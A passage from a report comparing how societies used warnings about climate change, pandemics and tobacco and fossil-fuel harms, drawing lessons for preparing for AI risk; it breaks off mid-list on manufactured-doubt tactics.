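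The improvement is also almost entirely a fall in expected future warming. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. If they had kept growing at the old rate, they would have reached about 49 billion tonnes in 2025 instead of 42.8 billion, and people would have emitted about 35 billion tonnes more over the ten years. By the rule of thumb, the slower growth avoided less than 0.02°C of warming. The rest of the improvement will come only if governments keep their policies and the slower growth continues, and the American reversals show that they may not.

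The optimists' strongest evidence is the growth of clean energy. Since the Paris Agreement, global renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as in UNEP's 2015 scenarios, and solar capacity seven times as fast. The world installed 553 gigawatts of solar power in 2024, about 15 times what the International Energy Agency had forecast, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Renewable energy and EV growth have far exceeded 2015 forecasts* (2025).

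But a solar panel lowers emissions only if somebody burns less fuel because of it. In the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), clean electricity met only about 40% of new energy demand in 2025. The Global Carbon Project estimates that solar, wind and the fuel saved by electric vehicles together met two thirds of new demand in 2026. By either estimate, fossil fuels still supplied part of the growth.

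Many countries have nonetheless cut their emissions. Over the past decade, annual emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries and rose by 7.2 billion in 124 others, according to UNEP figures reprinted by Desdemona Despair. Corinne Le Quéré of the Global Carbon Project says that countries on every continent are now lowering their emissions while their economies grow. Rich countries moving their factories abroad cannot explain all of the decline. In 2021 the American climate scientist Zeke Hausfather also counted the emissions from making the goods that each country imports, and still found 32 countries where emissions had fallen since 2005 as the economy grew.

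### How much of the improvement came from policy?

Emissions can also slow because technology gets cheaper or economies grow less, and neither has to result from the warning. In *Drivers of declining CO2 emissions in 18 developed economies* (2019), Le Quéré and colleagues studied countries whose emissions fell between 2005 and 2015. Renewable energy had replaced fossil fuels, and people were using less energy. Slower economic growth explained at least part of the drop in energy use, so governments cannot take credit for all of it. Countries with more renewable energy policies tended to cut emissions more, but only among these 18. Even there, the policies may not have caused the cuts, since countries that were already cutting emissions may have found it easier to pass them.

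In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (2020), Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser studied climate laws in 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. They found that each new law lowered CO2 emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% in the longer run. Over those 18 years the laws prevented about 38 billion tonnes of CO2, roughly one year of the world's emissions. The annual reduction was growing, however, and reached 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016.

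The 2026 UNEP report draws on more than 220 evaluations of individual policies. On average, power-sector policies lowered emissions by 9% compared with what would have happened without them, and carbon taxes and emissions trading lowered them by 5–13%. The results varied a lot with the policy's design and location. Evaluations like these usually compare power plants or regions covered by a policy with similar ones that are not, so they estimate the baseline from evidence rather than from a forecast. They show fairly clearly that policies lower emissions, but also that a typical policy falls far short of the 45% cut that UNEP's lowest path requires by 2035.

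Cheap solar power is hard to credit to either climate policy or technology alone. Germany's guaranteed prices for solar power, from 2000, and China's support for its factories created the mass market in which manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply. Attributing the lower price to technology alone leaves out these policies, which also benefited countries that had no such policies. But governments also had other motives, such as building up an export industry, so not all of the fall in price should be counted as a response to the climate warning.

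### Was the high-emission scenario a fair baseline?

Claims of success often rest on a comparison with a climate scenario called RCP8.5, which modellers published in 2011. Its updated version leads to about 4.4°C of warming by 2100. Many papers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as though it described what would happen if governments did nothing. Governments can claim more success when the baseline is worse, so people who want to give them little credit have reason to insist on a milder one.

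In *Nature* in 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters, who also works on the Global Carbon Project, criticised this use of the scenario. They pointed out that it was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. To reach it, the world would have to burn about five times as much coal by 2100, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal. On this view, much of the supposed progress consists of avoiding a future that was never going to happen.

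Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario in the same year. They calculated that the world's total CO2 emissions from 2005 to 2020 had stayed within 1% of it, and argued that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended heavily on estimates of emissions from land use, and that fossil emissions were already falling below those in the scenario. Even a perfect match up to 2020 would be weak evidence about emissions in 2100, since most of the scenario's extra coal use comes later.

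The scientists preparing the next set of scenarios, led by Detlef van Vuuren, have since judged that the highest emission levels have *become* implausible, citing falling renewable costs, the introduction of climate policy and recent emissions. If policy helped make the high-emissions scenario implausible, it may have been a reasonable description of a world without policy when it was written. But its assumption about coal was doubtful from the beginning, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

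The "nearly 4°C" projected around the time of Paris is a better baseline, because it extended the policies of the day and did not depend on a huge revival of coal. It still has two faults. It already included the effect of policies from before 2015, so it understates the whole response. It also came from forecasts that badly underestimated solar power, so part of the later fall in projected warming may just correct that mistake, which would overstate the response. Someone who thinks that cheap solar and slower growth would have come anyway might choose a baseline of about 3.3°C.

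The table compares all three baselines with the 2.8°C now projected. In the middle column, harm grows with the square of warming, an assumption economists often make because each further degree tends to do more damage than the one before. The last column is based on the assumption that the best feasible response would have held warming to 1.5°C.

| Warming by 2100 if nobody had acted | Share of warming averted | Share of harm averted, if harm grows with the square of warming | Share of the avoidable warming averted |
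|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3°C | 15% | 28% | 28% |
| 3.9°C | 28% | 48% | 46% |
| 4.4°C | 36% | 60% | 55% |

The last figure ranges from just over a quarter to just over a half, depending on the baseline.

### The score

| Entry | Climate change |
|---|---|
| Year of first credible warning | 1965, or 1979 for an estimate of how much warming to expect |
| Year of first binding measure | 1990 for a national carbon tax; 2005 for an international treaty in force |
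| Share of the harm averted | 15–60%, depending on the baseline and on how harm grows, and only if governments keep today's policies |
| Irreversible loss | Already serious and growing |
| Cost of acting | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year in investment, much of which would have gone into other power plants |

The cost of acting is hard to state exactly. Investment in renewable energy reached about $450 billion in 2024, but countries need new power plants in any case, so the true cost is the difference in price between renewable and fossil-fuel plants. That difference was considerable in the early years, when solar panels were expensive. UNEP notes that in most parts of the world a new solar plant is now cheaper than a new coal or gas plant.

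The response to climate change has partly succeeded compared with a world in which nobody acted, provided governments don't undo it. It achieved roughly half of what the best feasible response would have, or rather less if one uses the mildest baseline. It has missed the 1.5°C goal that governments set in Paris and is on course to miss the 2°C goal.

People who give the most weight to irreversible harm will judge the response most harshly. Low-lying island states are already becoming uninhabitable, according to a UN report covered in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*, and the sea-level rise expected by 2050 would double flooding across the tropical Pacific. Lowering the temperature later would not bring back lost species or the people who have died. Climate Action Tracker counts more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 alone.

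The strong form of the pessimists' claim, that societies use almost none of a warning, fits the first 25 years of the climate record rather well, but not the record as a whole. In 1990 Finland had its new tax, and most of the world had conferences and research programmes. The successes came later, mainly after 2005, and depended on decades of falling solar panel prices. A takeoff lasting a few years would leave no time for such a late improvement, so the early part of the climate record is the more worrying precedent for AI.

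## Did the world prepare for pandemics before and after COVID-19?

Unlike climate change, which builds gradually, new diseases arrive in separate outbreaks, and a small outbreak can warn of a large one. Governments had several such warnings in the two decades before COVID-19, and some also ran pandemic exercises and recorded what went wrong. Their preparation is a separate question from their response in early 2020, when many delayed action for weeks.

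### The warnings before 2020

Five outbreaks gave the clearest warnings. SARS and MERS matter most because, like COVID-19, they are caused by coronaviruses. The cost estimates in the table come from *A World at Risk* (2019), the first annual report of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank convened in 2018.

| Warning | What happened | What governments did with it |
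|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu, from 1997 | The virus killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed between people | The US Congress voted about $6 billion for flu preparation in 2005 and 2006; WHO members agreed on rules for sharing flu viruses and vaccines in 2011 |
| SARS, 2003 | A new coronavirus killed 774 people within months and cost over $40 billion in lost output | WHO members rewrote the International Health Regulations; Taiwan rebuilt its system for controlling epidemics |
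| H1N1 swine flu, 2009 | A true pandemic, but milder than feared, cost $45–55 billion | A WHO review in 2011 called the world "ill-prepared" for a severe one |
| MERS, from 2012 | A deadlier coronavirus reached South Korea in 2015 with one traveller, and 38 people died there | South Korea changed its laws on testing and contact tracing |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014–16 | Over 11,000 people died, and the epidemic cost $53 billion | The WHO created an emergencies programme and a rapid-response fund; donors founded a vaccine coalition |

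The Monitoring Board published its report on 18 September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia. Its members warned of "a very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease would kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. They reviewed the recommendations that experts made after H1N1 and Ebola, and found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. In 2018 only a third of countries could detect and contain outbreaks as well as international law required. Fifty-nine countries had written national plans, but none had fully funded its plan. The G7, a group of rich countries, had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries prepare, but had never checked whether its members did.

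Nobody could have closed such gaps in three months, so the report is more useful as a record of how prepared the world was in late 2019 than as another example of governments ignoring a warning.

### Two rehearsals

In October 2016 more than 950 British officials, health managers and emergency planners spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a flu pandemic. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes a scenario set in the seventh week of the outbreak, in which up to half the population would fall ill, between 200,000 and 400,000 people could die, and the country was still waiting for the vaccine it had ordered. Ministers and officials held four mock meetings of the national emergency committee.

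The organisers concluded that the chain of command was sound but that Britain's plans and resources were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of the plans. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some procedures were known only to staff who had worked through the 2009 pandemic and were now leaving. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local planners doubted that care providers could take them. The main one of the organisers' 22 lessons was that Britain needed a single plan setting out who would do what.

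Officials followed up part of this. Ministers commissioned draft emergency legislation, which later became the basis of the 2020 Coronavirus Bill, according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to 'breaking point' by pandemic*. The government also set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to work through the lessons. But in a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials still described the single plan as work for later. Preparations for a no-deal Brexit drew staff away from pandemic work. The health department had not meant to publish the Cygnus report, according to DHSC's *About Exercise Cygnus*, so doctors and opposition politicians could not press ministers to act on it.

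The public inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, found in 2024 that the government had learned no lessons from Cygnus, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. That is slightly too harsh, given the draft legislation. Her more serious criticism was that planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of a pandemic and treated a certain level of illness and death as inevitable, so they gave no thought to suppressing the disease. She concluded that Britain had prepared for the "wrong" pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

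Cygnus had the same weakness. The exercise began in week seven of a simulated outbreak, too late for containment, and tested treatment and the management of overwhelmed services. A smaller exercise earlier in 2016, Alice, used a MERS scenario and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but it attracted much less attention. Carrying out all 22 lessons of Cygnus would have done more to help hospitals and undertakers than to slow the virus.

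The American equivalent, Crimson Contagion, took place in August 2019 and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In its scenario, tourists brought a new bird flu home from China. By the 47th day after the first American case, forecasters expected 110 million people to fall ill and 586,000 to die. The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the exercise, and HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists what went wrong:

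- **Authority.** The department was supposed to lead the federal response, but it had no power to give tasks to other departments and no money to pay them.
- **Funding.** The law on major disasters did not mention pandemics, so the federal disaster fund would probably be closed to the department. It would need more than $10 billion at once, and Congress would have to vote it.
- **Supplies.** American factories could not make enough masks, needles, drugs or vaccines. Any delay in buying them abroad would let other countries get there first.
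- **Coordination.** States did not know which channel to use to ask for help, or why Washington refused some of their requests.

HuffPost, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons. It had only five months to act, and the final report is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American COVID-19 case. But the department noted that officials had shown the same confusion about disaster law in earlier exercises.

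### Warnings that people did use

Chinese officials concealed cases for months during the SARS outbreak. In 2005, WHO members responded by rewriting the International Health Regulations, a treaty that had covered only a few named diseases. Since 2007, the new version has required governments to report any outbreak that could become an international emergency and to build the laboratories and surveillance needed to detect one. But it has no penalties. Governments report on their own progress, and outside evaluation is voluntary, which helps explain why so few countries had met their obligations by 2018.

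The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for vaccines that companies have little commercial reason to develop. Germany, India, Japan, Norway, two large charities and the World Economic Forum founded it in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic. It had raised $750 million by June 2019, according to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board. MERS was among its first targets. Scientists working on MERS had already found how to lock the virus's spike protein into the shape the immune system needs to recognise, and several COVID-19 vaccines used the same change. The spike protein research is the best example of anticipatory prevention in the pandemic record, because it helped against a virus nobody had yet seen.

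Coronavirus vaccine research could have gone further before COVID-19. The vaccine researcher Peter Hotez has said that his team in Texas had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials by 2016 but could not find anyone to fund the trials because SARS had disappeared.

Taiwan and South Korea learned most from the earlier outbreaks. After SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan, the government created a national command centre in 2004, stockpiled masks and tightened infection control in hospitals. In South Korea in 2015, MERS spread from hospital to hospital while the health ministry kept the hospitals' names secret. The government then changed the law to let private companies get new tests approved quickly in an emergency and to let investigators trace contacts using phone and bank card records. When a traveller brought MERS back to South Korea in 2018, nobody else caught it.

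By the end of 2021 Taiwan had reported about 36 COVID-19 deaths per million people, South Korea about 110 and the United States about 2,500. The reforms don't explain the whole gap. New Zealand and Australia also kept deaths low without comparable experience of SARS or MERS, and like Taiwan they are islands that closed their borders. Reforms made after an outbreak did not always last. Canada founded a national public health agency after SARS killed 44 people there, but in 2019 the agency threw away about two million expired masks without replacing them.

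Most other preparation was for flu. By 2019 factories could make an estimated 6.4 billion doses of pandemic flu vaccine, and 151 laboratories in 115 countries tracked new strains. The Monitoring Board reported that researchers had made "very little progress" on drugs and vaccines for other respiratory diseases. Focusing on flu was reasonable in 2005, when H5N1 was spreading, but two coronavirus outbreaks in a decade should have led to broader preparation.

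### How well did rankings predict the outcome?

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. Their researchers scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on questions such as whether a country had a national laboratory system, a plan for emergencies and a record of following international rules. The average score was 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while South Korea was ninth, New Zealand 35th and China 51st.

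Within months the ranking looked badly wrong. Early studies found either that countries with higher scores had reported more COVID-19 deaths per person or that there was no clear link between scores and deaths. This is partly because high scorers tend to be rich countries with old populations, and COVID-19 is many times more dangerous to people of 80 than to people of 30. Rich countries also test more people and record deaths more completely, so their reported death rates look worse than those of countries where many victims died without a diagnosis.

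Thomas Bollyky, Joseph Dieleman and colleagues, writing in the *Lancet* in 2022, studied 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for age and other factors beyond a government's control. They still found no meaningful link between the Index and infections or the share of infected people who died. They did find fewer infections where people trusted one another more. They calculated that if people in every country had trusted one another as much as Danes do, the world might have had 40% fewer infections, provided that trust was the cause.

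Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached a different result in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They estimated deaths from the excess over normal years instead of from official COVID-19 counts, and compared each country's total with what its age structure would predict. Countries with higher scores then had fewer deaths on average. Several of the researchers had helped produce the Index and so had a stake in the result, but others can check their method. Many poor countries also keep incomplete death records, so the estimates for them come from statistical models. If those models use wealth or the quality of health care, which also raise a country's score, they could build in some of the link between scores and deaths.

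Even on the more favourable analysis, the United States did far worse than its score predicted. Jennifer Nuzzo and Ledesma examined this in a 2023 article, *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly during COVID?* The Index measured what a country had available, and the United States had excellent laboratories and scientists. But a score for laboratories is a poor guide to whether leaders will use them or people will follow advice. Governments probably gained something from the capacities the Index counts, but much less than its designers had hoped.

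### Why governments underspend on preparation

Preparation is cheap compared with a pandemic. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board estimated that an acceptable level of preparedness would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. For the whole world in 2019, that would have been roughly $8–15 billion a year. The Board's 2026 report estimates that COVID-19 and its effects will cost the world more than $50 trillion in output between 2020 and 2030, according to Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO*. Twenty years of preparation at the higher price would have cost $300 billion, or 0.6% of that loss, so reducing the loss by 1% would have more than covered it.

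Voters are one reason governments don't spend more on preparedness. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results from American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with data on disaster damage and federal spending. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but made no measurable gain where it had spent more on preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. A president who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to favor relief over preparedness, even though preparedness prevents so much damage.

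The $15 figure is less certain than the voting pattern. Washington often gives preparedness grants to places after an unusually bad disaster. Damage there would probably fall back towards normal in later years anyway, which could make the grants look more effective than they were. But even if the true return were a fifth of the estimate, preparedness would still save $3 for every dollar spent.

Other researchers have questioned the word "myopic". In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Sean Gailmard and John Patty used a mathematical model to show that sensible voters could behave in the same way. Voters can see that a flooded town needs relief, but they cannot easily tell whether a new flood wall is necessary or a favour to the politician's friends. They may withhold credit for prevention because they suspect waste. If this is right, better evidence about what prevention achieves could change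 how people vote. Consistent with this, Americans in a survey experiment by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino became more willing to support preparedness spending after they learned about its benefits.

Healy and Malhotra's data and these replies don't cover pandemics, which are rarer than floods and harder to imagine. The incentive to prepare is probably even weaker for pandemics, because much of the benefit goes to foreigners. A country that detects an outbreak early protects other countries, including those that spent nothing, so each government is tempted to free ride. The poorest countries have the most urgent competing needs, and the Monitoring Board expected most of them to spend their limited World Bank aid on other things. No global authority can tax the countries that would benefit from better preparation.

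The international bodies meant to make up the difference were short of money too. Nearly 80% of the WHO's budget came from voluntary contributions, most of which donors had earmarked for specific purposes. The World Bank had set up insurance to pay out early in an outbreak, but the conditions for a payout were so strict that it was of little use.

### Panic and neglect

The Monitoring Board calls the result a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily while a disease frightens people and stop when the fear passes. After the first American Ebola cases in 2014, Congress allocated $5.4 billion in emergency money, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. Some of it helped to fund the office that later ran Crimson Contagion. The White House also created a pandemic unit, but merged it into other offices in 2018. The national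 stockpile handed out about 85 million high-grade masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them.

Emergency funding is a poor way to pay for pandemic preparation. Stockpiled masks expire, trained staff leave and laboratories need money every year, so a country that pays for these things once will have lost much of the benefit a decade later. Emergency funding also comes after an outbreak has started, when everyone else is trying to buy the same goods.

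But spending does not fall all the way back each time. The revised Health Regulations, the WHO emergencies programme and CEPI all remained after the panic that produced them, and the WHO's emergency fund paid for rapid responses to 70 separate events in 48 countries between 2015 and 2019. Nigerian officials contained Ebola quickly in 2014 with systems they had built before it arrived. Institutions and rules tend to survive, while the money to run them dwindles. By September 2019 the WHO fund was empty after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

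### The years since COVID-19

Every government has known since 2020 that a pandemic can be disastrous. Global Issues' *The race to build a pandemic-proof world* (2026) reports that the WHO has counted more than seven million COVID-19 deaths. The true toll is much higher. If experiencing a disaster were enough to make societies prepare, they should have become better prepared since then.

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics, on 20 May 2025. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries share dangerous viruses and bacteria and the products made from them. Under the annex, laboratories and governments would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation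 and the rest at affordable prices.

Each side has a reason to want the bargain because it needs something from the other. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples abroad, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The 2011 rules on flu settled that dispute, but they don't apply to other diseases. The annex would extend the same kind of exchange to all pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

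Negotiators missed their original May 2026 deadline for the annex. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, and members now hope to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026). They have scheduled three more rounds for January, February and March, the news agency AFP reported in Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). In September they were still discussing which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should supervise the system, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Governments cannot ratify the treaty until they settle the annex, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen*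 (2026), and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. That probably means 2028 at the earliest, eight years after the pandemic began, compared with four years for the revised Health Regulations after SARS.

WHO members were quicker to amend those Regulations. In 2024 they adopted amendments that created a new top level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and these took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States rejected them. It also says that its withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty. The United States had long been the WHO's largest funder.

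In August 2025 the US health department also began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines using mRNA, the technology behind two of the first COVID-19 vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections like COVID-19 and flu. They do protect less well against infection than against severe illness, but they are valuable for a future pandemic because a factory can switch quickly to a new virus by changing the genetic code it uses. The decision reduced investment in one of the few kinds of preparation that had clearly worked.

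Aid to help other countries prepare for pandemics rose and then fell. In 2022 donors set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank with less than $2 billion, against an estimated shortfall of about $10 billion a year. Development aid for health has since fallen back to its 2009 level.

Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), which announces the panel's latest report, concludes that "the world is not safer from pandemics". Vaccines against mpox, a disease related to smallpox, took about two years to reach the poor countries that needed them, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. The Board's mandate ends in 2026, and it has asked governments to create a permanent monitor to replace it. United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), the text of a declaration that governments prepared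 for a meeting on 25 September, describes the world as "still insufficiently prepared".

The Board is an advocacy body as well as a monitor, so its pessimism needs some checking. The WHO detected nearly twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015, but some of the increase may come from better detection, which is a success. Scientists also understand coronaviruses far better than they did in 2019, and CEPI is working towards producing vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In autumn 2025 Britain held its first national pandemic exercise since Cygnus, this time with a virus other than flu. However, the Board's comparison of vaccine deliveries does not depend on detection, and governments have cut aid.

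### The score

The grid separates preparation before COVID-19 from preparation since, because governments have had little time to finish the second.

| Entry | Before COVID-19 | Since COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of first credible warning | 2003 for coronaviruses; earlier for flu | 2020 |
| Year of first binding measure | 2007, when the revised Health Regulations took effect | 2025, when the 2024 amendments to them took effect in most countries; the Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force |
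| Share of the harm averted | Small in most countries, larger in Taiwan and South Korea | Unknown until another severe pandemic |
| Irreversible loss | More than 7 million recorded deaths; about 15 million in 2020 and 2021 on the WHO's wider estimate | Further deaths from COVID-19, mpox and Ebola |
| Cost of acting | A few billion dollars a year at most, much of it for flu | Billions of dollars at first, now falling |

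The share of harm averted is especially hard to estimate here because preparation and emergency response work together. A mask stockpile saves nobody if officials don't distribute it. South Korea's death rate gives some idea of how many deaths were avoidable. If every country had kept deaths to that rate, 110 per million, fewer than 900,000 people would have died by the end of 2021, compared with the WHO's estimate of about 15 million. That standard is probably too demanding, since South Korea also responded fast and had advantages that poorer countries could not copy. But even if the best feasible response would have saved only half of the 15 million, most governments had done little before 2020 to make that response possible.

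Taiwan and South Korea refute the strong form of the pessimists' claim, that societies make almost no use of warnings. But each reformed after people had died at home, while countries that had seen SARS and MERS only from abroad mostly kept preparing for flu. If governments treat AI the same way, an accident in one country may lead to serious reform there and little elsewhere, even though an AI system can spread across borders as easily as a virus.

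## What did tobacco and fossil fuel companies know, and did their campaigns cause the delay?

Governments neglected pandemic preparation without anyone campaigning for that, but some tobacco and fossil fuel companies stood to lose a lot of money if people heeded the warnings. Court findings show that the big American tobacco companies campaigned for decades to make strong evidence look uncertain, a tactic known as manufactured doubt. Exxon's public statements about the climate contradicted the work of its own scientists. It is harder to tell whether such campaigns explain why governments acted so late.

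### The tobacco companies' "open question"

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. In December 1953 Ernst Wynder and colleagues published an experiment in which they painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice, and 44% of the mice developed cancers.

In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met and hired a public relations firm. They also agreed that no company would claim its cigarettes were less harmful than its rivals', according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). A company that advertised a safer cigarette would have been admitting that the others were dangerous. On 4 January 1954 they published a full-page newspaper advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement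 to Cigarette Smokers* (1954). They wrote that they believed cigarettes did not injure health, and promised to pay for research by respected scientists. They continued to call the link between smoking and cancer an open question for more than forty years.

In 1954 this was partly true. Kessler (2006), the trial court's opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, dated the scientific consensus to 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes disease. But the companies already knew of many carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they published the advertisement.

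The best-known evidence of the tobacco companies' intentions is a 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, an entry in a wiki about public relations, quotes the line "Doubt is our product". The writer, whose identity is uncertain, called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The document only proposed some advertisements, so it cannot show what the whole industry did. A 1972 memo by Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, is better evidence because he was describing past practice. As quoted by SourceWatch, he wrote that for nearly twenty years the strategy had consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

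The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law written mainly for organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler held a nine-month trial without a jury and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. In 2006 she found that the companies had lied about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine levels, "light" cigarettes, marketing to young people and secondhand smoke, and had suppressed research and documents. She rejected the allegation that they had deliberately kept safer cigarettes off the market. The appeals court upheld most of her judgment. The Department of Justice's brief for the government in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* states that the companies' lawyer told the appeals judges he was not challenging any finding of fact.

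The penalties were mild. An earlier ruling had barred the government from recovering past profits, and the Justice Department was disappointed that Kessler did not grant all its other requests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She ordered the companies to publish corrections, which they began doing in 2017, 63 years after the Frank Statement.

### How good were Exxon's forecasts?

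In July 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black told the company's top managers that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could make the planet hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years. Exxon then started its own climate research. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) examines how much the company learned from that research.

They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers for global temperature forecasts that included the assumed amount of CO2 or other warming influence. Seven internal memos and five published papers, dated 1977 to 2003, qualified. These contained 16 projections, 12 of which came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academics. Exxon's scientists had passed on the other four from outside researchers.

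They compared each projection with the warming thermometers recorded from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended. A projection counted as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the difference between the projected and observed trends. Ten of the 16 (63%) passed. Some graphs contained several projections for different emissions scenarios, and if each graph or table counts once, 10 of 12 (83%) passed. A forecaster who understands the climate well can still guess future emissions wrongly, so they also compared warming relative to the change in greenhouse gases and other influences. On that test, 75% passed by either count.

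They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. If the no-warming forecast is off by 0.8°C on average and a projection is off by 0.2°C, the projection scores 75%.

| | Exxon's scientists | Academic and government scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Projections | 16, from 1977 to 2003 | 18, from 1970 to 2007 |
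| Average projected warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |

The "63 to 83%" figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a projection with wide error bars passes the accuracy test more easily. The earliest projection, from 1977, clearly exaggerated the warming. The skill scores are more informative and support the conclusion that Exxon's scientists knew as much as other climate scientists. The three projections James Hansen showed the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

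The researchers had a stake in the result. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell shares in them. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has backed such campaigns, helped pay for the research. But the company's documents are public, and anyone can repeat the calculations.

### What Exxon said in public, and its reply

A 1988 Exxon memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the greenhouse effect. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. By then Exxon's own scientists had been making reasonable predictions for almost twenty years. They had also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced in 1995 that it had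 detected this warming. Yet in 2004 the company was still citing scientific uncertainty about the human role in climate change.

Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of CO2 in the air would differ from those of 450, because the models were "not that good". In 1982, Exxon itself had projected a difference of 1.3°C.

ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. A spokesman said in 2023 that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. The company has cited a 2019 case brought by New York's attorney general, in which a judge cleared it of misleading investors about the future cost of climate regulation. The judge said he was not absolving the company of responsibility for climate change. The case did not address what the company had told the public about the science.

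In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, criticised in print an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes. He objected that it combined statements by Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999, and used too narrow a sample of advertisements. Supran and Oreskes then analysed the two companies separately and still found that both had misled the public.

The company also says in its defence that its scientists published their research. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so any government could have read much of what Exxon knew. This weakens the charge of secrecy but does not justify Raymond's statements.

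### How to make strong evidence look weak

Neither industry needed to prove its product safe. It only had to make the question seem unsettled, and both used much the same methods.

1. Pay for contrary research. The tobacco companies funded projects that their lawyers directed, and then cited the results as independent science. They set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to study secondhand smoke in a way that would hide their involvement. The lead industry had been funding reassuring research on leaded petrol since the 1920s.
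2. Demand certainty. Scientists always have some doubts left, so a company that calls for more research before any regulation can go on doing so indefinitely. It can present this as scientific caution, and the public may not notice that no amount of evidence would ever be enough.
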